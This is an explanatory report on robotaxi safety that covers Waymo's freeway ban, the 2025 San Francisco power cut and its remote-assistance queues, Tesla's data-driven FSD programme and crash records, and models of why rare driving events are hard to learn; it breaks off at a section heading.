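At the end of November 2026, Waymo was still working on the final freeway remedy, Rivers reports. California's ban has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Handling the closures that caused the earlier incidents would be weak evidence of that. Waymo would do better to test the cars on closures its engineers had not used to develop the remedy, including traffic breaks and lanes blocked by a single patrol car, and to publish how many the cars handled correctly.

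## The San Francisco power cut and the role of remote human help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out along major roads. Many Waymo cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on when they could have kept going, and some of them blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance. Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls had involved the opposite mistake, in which a car drove on when it should have waited. Waymo suspended its service on the evening of the power cut and resumed most of it the next day.

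### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in turn. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. At some of them, the car sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it could go, and stood still until the agent answered. Waymo introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages. They were sensible because a car that mistakes a working red light for a dead one may drive into cross traffic.

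Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and emergency-call records. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
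| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
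| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The surge in requests came five hours after the first signals failed. Waymo did not explain the delay, but the sun set just before 5 p.m., and a dead signal may be harder to recognise on an unlit street. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that mobile networks also failed, which could have cut some cars off from the agents, but Waymo attributes the slow answers to the number of requests.

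Suspending the service didn't clear the streets, because cars already out still had to get past dark signals to park or reach a depot.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition, which covers stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is nearly two stops per car on average, though some news reports misread the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers moved two more, a spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), while the city's records show that emergency workers moved at least four. The length and location of the stops are not public, so the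 total does not show how many were long or blocked main roads.

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these counts are too low, because staff were busy with the emergency, but says it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

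Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had some warning of this weakness on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers handling another emergency called the hotline five times without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly fair, since the cars were following their instructions. But the instruction to wait for a person was also a design decision, and Waymo kept it as its fleet grew.

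### What happens when a car sends a request

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026) compared its staff's advice to the information that dispatchers give human truck drivers. Waymo's letter of 17 February explains its own process in more detail:

1. The car's software encounters something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently go ahead.
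2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The agent examines the scene and answers. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. Meanwhile, the ADS stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.
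5. If advice arrives, the ADS compares it with what the sensors currently detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

Waymo doesn't describe the agent's screen in the letter. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's next planned action.

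Waymo's remote help process usually takes seconds. Agents don't watch cars between requests, so nobody at the company is likely to notice a car that is making a mistake without requesting help.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half of its agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced team, all in the United States, dealt with collisions, police and towing.

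The companies also have to decide what a car does if nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. But in San Francisco, many cars still had a connection and were waiting in a queue for remote help, often at a junction. Standing still may have kept those cars out of a collision, but it slowed other people's journeys and made some emergencies more dangerous.

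### Advice and remote driving

Connection delays matter much more when a person drives the car remotely than when they only give it advice. Video takes time to reach the operator, and commands take time to travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research that suggests a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car doing 40 mph travels more than five metres in that time.

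Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The difference adds very little to an exchange in which the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply. The senator's office treats it as a safety risk, which it would be if the agents were driving the cars remotely.

Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close, for a car stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

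Tesla allows its remote staff to do more, including driving a car directly. In its letter to Markey, the company described this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. This could clear one car from a junction quickly, but it takes an operator's whole attention, so clearing hundreds would be slow.

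*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) rejects the distinction and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. Koopman asks whether the car and its remote staff are safe together. The distinction matters for engineering, because an agent who answers a question does not have to react within a fraction of a second. It matters much less for deciding who is responsible, since one wrong answer can send a car through a junction.

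### How often cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen considerably.

Cruise was more open, though only after its crash in San Francisco. In November 2023 it told CNBC that its cars requested help about once every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote on the forum Hacker News that remote staff assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that the cars resolved many requests before anyone looked at them. Both figures are Cruise's own and describe cars in busy cities three years ago.

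Waymo's seventy agents, each helping one car, could assist at most about 2.3% of a 3,000-car fleet at once. The limit is somewhat higher as a share of the cars that are driving, since others are parked or charging. The share being helped at any given time may be far lower.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

Waymo can run its service with few agents because requests from different cars normally arrive at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

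These figures are an illustration, not Waymo's data. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a city, each sends one request every two hours, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 400 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which keeps about three agents busy. Now suppose a blackout makes each car send a request every three minutes. That makes 16,000 requests an hour, and keeping up with them takes about 133 agents.

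If only 70 agents are available, they can answer 140 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 5.7 minutes instead of every three, and spends the extra 2.7 minutes waiting. This assumes that all 70 agents stop working on other cities. If only half do, the wait rises to more than eight minutes. By then, the waiting cars are blocking other traffic, including other robotaxis, some of which may send their own requests.

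More staff would shorten the queue, but a company would have to pay them to be available for an event that may come once a year. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will take cars out of service if necessary. Taking cars out of service works best before the streets are full of waiting cars.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut and tell its cars. A single dark signal could be a working light that the cameras can't see properly, but during a power cut it is almost certainly dead, so the car has less reason to ask for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests now also triggers an internal alert. Both changes respond to what went wrong in December, and neither requires the cars to recognise dark signals any better.

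### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman thinks robotaxis can't yet operate generally without remote assistants. He regards today's services as a combination of computer and human driver, whose safety depends on four conditions. The car must detect when it needs help and request it. The assistant must understand the scene, and must have the time and authority to resolve the problem. The service must also limit the effects of the assistant's mistakes.

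Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. Some of the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 had failed to recognise the closure, so they had no reason to request human help. During the power cut, cars sent too many requests. Waymo could program its cars to request help at even slight uncertainty, which might catch more closed lanes but would also lengthen the queue in the next blackout. To reduce both kinds of error, the software has to get better at estimating when it is likely to be wrong.

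A remote agent joins partway through an event and may need to know what happened earlier. Koopman's examples include whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit, and whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. He thinks working this out can take tens of seconds or longer, but the aim is to answer in a few seconds. On the night of the power cut, some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. Under Waymo's system, requests from two cars in the same jam could go to agents in different countries.

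Remote help depends on agents having the time and authority to act. In the Cruise crash, the robotaxi moved off again too quickly for an agent to intervene. During the San Francisco power cut, agents could have helped many of the waiting cars but did not reach them in time.

A remote agent who answers promptly may still be unable to move the car. San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told a city hearing in March 2026 that this sometimes happens when firefighters ask Waymo to move a car, and that they then have to move it themselves. A car that can reject unsafe advice can also reject advice that would get it out of the way, or fail to carry it out.

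The day before that hearing, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo blocked the street as paramedics approached, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a nearby garage within two minutes of arriving. Local officials said the incident did not significantly affect the emergency response. Austin had trained its emergency workers for this, but moving the car still depended on a nearby officer being able to leave other work at a shooting.

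A car can reject a remote agent's suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but a Waymo in Austin acted on the advice of an agent who wrongly answered "No" to a question about a school bus. Markey's office cites that case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence, since Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local one, but this agent worked in Michigan. After a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining, which may prevent a second error by the same person.

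### Planning for the next emergency

A blackout is a fairly mild test of a driverless fleet because the roads remain usable. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff after a catastrophic failure.

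San Francisco has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test those plans with local agencies. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. It did not commit to connecting its software directly to the fire department's "avoid the area" notices. From 1 July 2026, a state law required companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

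Three days after that date, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after the Independence Day fireworks, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures left them with nowhere to go, and some stood for so long that their batteries ran flat. Marking a power cut on the map would not have helped, and an agent could not have suggested a clear path if there was none. But Waymo knew when the fireworks would take place and could have kept more cars out of the area.

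A fault in a company's own system can also stop a whole fleet. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, but nobody was hurt. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) reports that the police blamed a "system malfunction" but did not explain it.

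Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger, surnamed Lu, was stuck for nearly two hours. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he says his calls through the car's screen kept disconnecting. As in San Francisco, people could not reach the company when many of its cars had stopped at once. By late April, China had suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

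## Tesla's attempt to cover rare events with more driving data

Waymo's engineers have fixed most of their cars' failures one kind at a time, after the failures occurred in a fleet of a few thousand vehicles. Tesla hopes to find rare situations sooner by collecting data from its customers' cars. Its programme is the largest practical test so far of the idea that enough driving data will cover rare situations.

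Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that a human must supervise. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Customers had driven 1 billion miles with it by April 2024 and nearly 10 billion by April 2026, according to *Elon Musk's FSD Vision* (2026), a post on the vendor Basenor's blog. Tesla's robotaxis use related software at Level 4.

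### Cameras, one network and clips from customers

Tesla's cars sense the road with cameras alone. The company does not use lidar, and it began dropping radar in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). A single network, trained end to end, turns the camera images into driving decisions. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, explained why the company uses such a network in a talk that Teslarati, a Tesla news site, summarised in October 2025. A driver has to judge whether an animal on the road is about to cross or stay put, and programmers would struggle to write a rule for that. A network might learn the difference from enough recordings.

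Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 130 million miles a day, so the fleet would need roughly two days to match the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles are uneventful and add little. Merritt (2025), in another summary of the talk, describes triggers that pick out rare cases, such as complex junctions or unpredictable behaviour. Tesla trains the network on the most useful clips and also uses a neural-network simulator.

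The triggers that select clips for training matter as much as the mileage. A clip reaches the training set only if something marks it as unusual, perhaps the driver suddenly taking over. If the car and the driver both miss a road worker's signal, the event may not set off a trigger.

Tesla feeds the network ordinary navigation maps, whereas Waymo also relies on detailed maps that it prepares in advance. A car that doesn't need detailed maps could in principle drive on any road, and outdated ones can't mislead it. But it can't check a detailed map to help tell whether a stop sign is fixed in place or held by a person.

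Waymo collects far less driving data, but its lidar and radar measure distances that Tesla's network has to estimate from images. Critics also note that sun can blind a camera and fog or snow can obstruct it (Boshouwers, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*). Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says a camera-only system can't match his company's safety figures (DSHR's Blog, 2026), though he is not a neutral judge.

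NHTSA examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's FSD software was on and glare, dust or something similar had reduced visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact. In several, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a new way of processing the cameras' raw signal solves the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know which cars had it. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall.

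Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had stopped it from identifying such crashes consistently. This is a serious weakness because Tesla's method depends on finding the right clips.

### From safety monitors to empty cars

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of Model Y cars and a safety monitor in each. The cars avoided bad weather and complex junctions, according to Profit's *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (2025). That July, a rider posted that his 42-minute trip was almost perfect, except that the monitor had to step in at a railway crossing (Fortune, 2025). The mileages below are Tesla's own claims, reported in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026), Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's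 *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

| Date | Driverless miles so far | State of the service |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | None | Austin only, with a monitor in every car |
| January 2026 | Count begins on the 22nd | First cars in Austin run without a monitor |
| Late July 2026 | 380,000 | Orlando and Tampa join Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million | Most cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area have no monitor; the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, takes its first public riders in Austin |
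| 18 October 2026 | 3.11 million | 68% of the miles are in Austin |

Tesla's robotaxi fleet averaged about 15,000 driverless miles a day between late July and 3 September, and about 47,000 a day over the next six weeks. Much of the growth came from adding cars. In June, Texas had authorised 42 Tesla robotaxis, and Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, counted only 14 running without a monitor across all of Tesla's markets. By October, the state had authorised 811. Waymo's fleet still drives several times as far each day.

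Tesla also limits where and when the service runs. When it entered new cities, it kept to quieter neighbourhoods outside their centres, according to a Reuters report quoted by the blog Live in the Future. In September the cars ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., fewer hours than before, and in October Tesla extended service to midnight in Austin. The cars stay off highways, and they drove 113,000 of the 3.11 million miles, or under 4%, in rain. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reported that Tesla uses human drivers in the Bay Area because it has not applied for California's driverless permits.

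Such limits can make a service much less useful. A Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a five-mile trip that normally takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026). That was in the spring, when the fleet was much smaller.

### No injuries in 3.11 million miles

Tesla reports that its driverless cars injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that is right, cars only as safe as human drivers would have had about one chance in 9,000 of avoiding any injury crashes, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

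Tesla made the estimate itself, however, and it is fair only if it accounts for the roads and hours the company chose. By that estimate, human drivers would be expected to have just over 0.5 collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, so they might well have hit nobody either. The record covers far too short a distance to compare deaths, since Americans drive about 25 times as far for each death.

AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) notes that the total excludes miles driven with monitors on board and miles driven by Cybercabs under test. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that two robotaxi crashes with monitors on board caused minor injuries in 2025. Two crashes in September 2026 involving test Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a human driver also caused minor injuries.

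NHTSA's file on automated driving systems contains 43 reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) gives the highest speed as 29 mph. In many of the crashes, the Tesla was stopped or barely moving, and in some, another driver ran into it. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* (2026) reported that in April, for example, a pickup truck hit a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign.

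Four of the 43 reports concern the Cybercab, and other drivers appear to have caused two of those incidents. In the third, a Cybercab with a monitor on board drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park. In the fourth, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. Both cars treated unsuitable ground as road. Nobody was hurt, but a mistake that is harmless at 3 to 5 mph might not be at 50 mph.

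By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (2026) compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor crash every 229,000 miles for American drivers and concludes that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. The comparison is probably unfair, because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that human drivers often don't report.

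Waymo is a better comparison because it reports crashes under the same rule. Jacobs, in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, put Waymo's rate at one crash every 98,600 miles. Tesla's early rate was worse, even with monitors ready to intervene, but with 14 crashes, chance could explain much of the difference. The 21 reports added since July amount to about one every 75,000 to 130,000 driverless miles, depending on how far the crash reports lag behind the mileage figures. That is close to Waymo's rate, but Tesla was driving on slower roads.

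### Why ten billion supervised miles are weak evidence

Tesla's much larger driving record comes from customers who were supposed to be watching the road. According to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, the company claims that cars using its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software travel about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with 699,000 miles for American drivers in general. Tesla's figure therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver.

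Suppose one version of the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers correct 99 out of 100. Another makes one every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have grown less attentive and correct only 90 out of 100. Both will crash about once every million miles. Without drivers, the first version would crash ten times as often. Crash figures with drivers present can't distinguish the two versions because they leave out the mistakes that drivers correct, which are the ones that matter most for a driverless car.

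Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off before a flooded street or confusing roadworks, the record of its driving will leave out the hardest miles.

The sevenfold advantage has other problems. In a letter to NHTSA that draws on a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objects that Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars but compared them with a broader group, crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. Tesla also compared its cars with an average American vehicle that is much older and lacks newer safety features. And it attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's figure therefore leaves out a crash if the driver took control six seconds before impact to correct the software's mistake.

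How often people had to intervene would be much better evidence. Tesla has not published this figure for its monitors, and the best public figures for customers come from volunteers. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the volunteers recorded 724 highway miles between critical interventions, up from 85 on the previous year's versions. In Karpathy's terms, that is between two and three nines of reliability per mile. The system had improved rapidly but was still far from reliable enough to remove the driver.

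Supervised miles are more useful for finding failures than for proving that few remain. When a driver takes over, Tesla gets an example of a situation its software may have handled badly, but finding an example does not fix the problem. According to the senator's office, former Tesla staff who labelled video clips told Reuters they had repeatedly seen cars fail to avoid roadworks or pull over for emergency vehicles. They did not say how common these failures were or whether later versions still made them.

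### What Tesla withholds

Tesla accounts for about 85% of the driver-assistance crashes that carmakers report to NHTSA, nearly 4,000 in total, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. He acknowledges that this share may simply reflect how far Tesla's customers drive with such software on. Tesla has blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports. It also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

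Without the crash description, outsiders can't tell whether a crash involved a rare situation or who caused it. They also can't check whether an update fixed a fault without knowing the software version. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage either, so nobody can use the reports to calculate a crash rate for comparable roads.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance on stopped in a live freeway lane and was hit by another vehicle. Both drivers died. The software may have misread the road, or it may have stopped because the driver was not responding, but the public files don't establish which.

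Tesla is now more open about its robotaxis. By May 2026, NHTSA had published crash descriptions that the company had previously withheld, including those of two crashes that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. Waymo goes further by letting anyone download its data on crashes and miles driven.

### Speeding near schools

In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 Model Y cars and Cybercabs. The evidence is three social media videos and four incidents in NHTSA's database, none of them a crash, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) reports that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open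 a formal defect investigation.

The lower limit in a school zone often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so a car has to read the sign and also check the time or the lights. The cars may have failed to do this, or they may have driven a little too fast, as many people do. The second explanation would expose a different weakness in Tesla's method, because a network that learns from human driving can pick up bad habits, and more of the same driving would reinforce them.

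### How far the data has taken Tesla

Tesla's customers had supervised about 37 times as many miles of automated driving as Waymo had driven without a human driver, yet Waymo had by far the larger and less restricted driverless service. More data had not been enough to produce a car that could drive anywhere without supervision. Waymo also has lidar, radar and detailed maps, however, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the data contributed.

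Some of FSD's failures happened in common situations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, most commonly cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla later acted to fix the problem. Tesla's fleet passes enormous numbers of traffic lights every day, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain most of these mistakes.

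Even so, the software was probably far more reliable in 2026 than in January 2025, at least on the roads where Tesla runs it. At the volunteers' rate of one critical intervention every 724 miles, a driver would have needed to take over about 4,300 times in 3.11 million miles. City streets differ from highways, but empty cars could hardly have gone through that many such moments without hurting anybody.

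Tesla is still introducing version 15, which will have about ten times as many parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. Its robotaxis already run early versions with about 40% of the planned improvements, according to Teslarati. In early September, Elluswamy expected the remaining improvements to allow 24-hour service in the "next month or so". ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that in late October Tesla still listed operating around the clock, on faster roads and in more kinds of weather as goals for the rest of the year. Elluswamy told analysts that the main obstacles were still technological but could become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

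Tesla also expects to offer unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026). Musk's earlier dates are a reason to treat this one with caution. Owners will want to drive in heavy rain, on freeways and through unfamiliar towns, where Tesla's driverless cars have so far driven little or not at all.

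## Why rare events are hard to learn from driving data

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driving software on, yet they still have to supervise it. Even a fleet that large may never encounter some kinds of events, and a neural network may learn little from the few examples the fleet collects of others. Training also aims to reduce average error, which can be low even if the car makes the same dangerous mistake every time a particular rare situation comes up.

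### Two worlds with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagines two worlds in which a test car meets dangerous surprises equally often. One world has few kinds of surprise, and the other has so many that each kind is extremely rare. The table divides all his mileages by 100, which leaves the proportions unchanged. In both worlds the car drives 10 million miles, and engineers completely fix every kind of surprise it meets.

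| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Miles between surprises before the test | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds the car never meets | Almost certainly none | About 99,000 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left | About 10,100 |

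In the world with many kinds of surprise, the engineers make almost a thousand repairs, but the car goes only 1% further between surprises. Each kind had about a 1 in 100 chance of occurring during the test, so about 99% of them remain.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a heavy tail of rare events could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the cars and fixing each failure. He doesn't claim to know whether real roads have such a tail, and the slide that describes the real world as heavy-tailed has a question mark in its title.

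A company could get some evidence of whether surprises come in few kinds or many by counting how often its own failures repeat. In the world with few kinds, about 900 of the 1,000 surprises would repeat an earlier one, compared with only about five in the world with many. Waymo's recalls include many repeats, such as closed lanes and stopped school buses. But companies tend to file recalls over faults that recur, so their recalls might include many repeats in either world.

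More driving eventually helps. A fleet that drove 10 billion miles, roughly what Tesla's customers had covered by April 2026, would meet each of the 100,000 kinds of event about ten times. But real events are not all equally rare. Besides those that happen once in a billion miles, there may be many more that happen once in a hundred billion.

Finding even a modest number of rare kinds of failure takes a long time. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), compares the task to collecting a full set of cards from packets that each contain one random card. By the paper's formula, a company facing 1,000 equally common kinds of failure would need about 7,500 encounters to see them all, and finding the last ten kinds would take 39% of those encounters.

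The number of encounters needed depends heavily on how many kinds of event each repair covers. In Koopman's example, a repair never helps with any other kind, so the total of 7,500 is the most pessimistic answer. If each repair covered ten related kinds, the company would need about 520 encounters. Chang and colleagues describe what may be a narrow repair, in a driving system that was involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023 and a potentially fatal one with a parked school bus in 2025. They infer that the maker fixed its handling of fire trucks but not of service vehicles in general, although their only evidence for the fix is that no more fire truck crashes came to light.

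### Learning an event after seeing it

A car's software may also fail to learn from a rare event that the fleet has already recorded. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make this argument in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, written for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They consider a network that learns by stochastic gradient descent, in which a program shows the network one example at a time and slightly adjusts its weights after each to reduce the error on that example.

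In the model, 90% of examples are of one common kind, and many rare kinds share the other 10%. A common example has two equally correct answers, but the data include only one, chosen at random. On the road, this could be an obstacle that a driver can safely pass on either side. Each rare kind has a single correct answer, which the network has to store along a separate direction in a d-dimensional space. Let p be the probability that an example is of a particular rare kind, and T the number of examples the network has processed.

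1. The rare kind appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT.
2. Common examples push the same weight in random directions, depending on which answer the data recorded. These pushes partly cancel, so after T of them the total is typically about √T.
3. Each random push is spread over d dimensions, and only about 1/√d of it lies along the direction that matters. The noise therefore grows as √(T/d).
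4. Dividing signal by noise gives p√(Td). The network learns the rare kind reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes about 1/(d p²) examples.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the event appears in one of every million examples. The network needs about a billion examples, which contain the event roughly 1,000 times. If the event is ten times rarer, the network needs 100 billion examples, which contain it 10,000 times. A rarer event therefore takes longer to turn up, and the network also has to see it more times.

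The estimate of how the overall error falls is based on the assumption that the rare kinds follow a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the kind at rank i is proportional to 1/i^β. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern. The tail is heavier when β is closer to 1.

Suppose the network has learned every kind up to rank i and fails on the rest. Its error, ε, is the combined probability of the remaining kinds, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The probability of the kind at rank i is then proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this for p gives the number of examples needed:

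T ≈ 1 / (d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

The error therefore falls as T^(−(β−1)/2β). For β = 2 the exponent is 0.25, and cutting the error a hundredfold takes 100 million times as much data. For β = 1.25 it is 0.1, and the same cut takes 10²⁰ times as much.

The heavy tail would slow learning even without the noise. If one sighting were enough to learn each kind, the exponents would be 0.5 and 0.2, and the hundredfold cut would take 10⁴ or 10¹⁰ times as much data. The random pushes from common examples square those multiples, to 10⁸ and 10²⁰.

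### Problems with the argument

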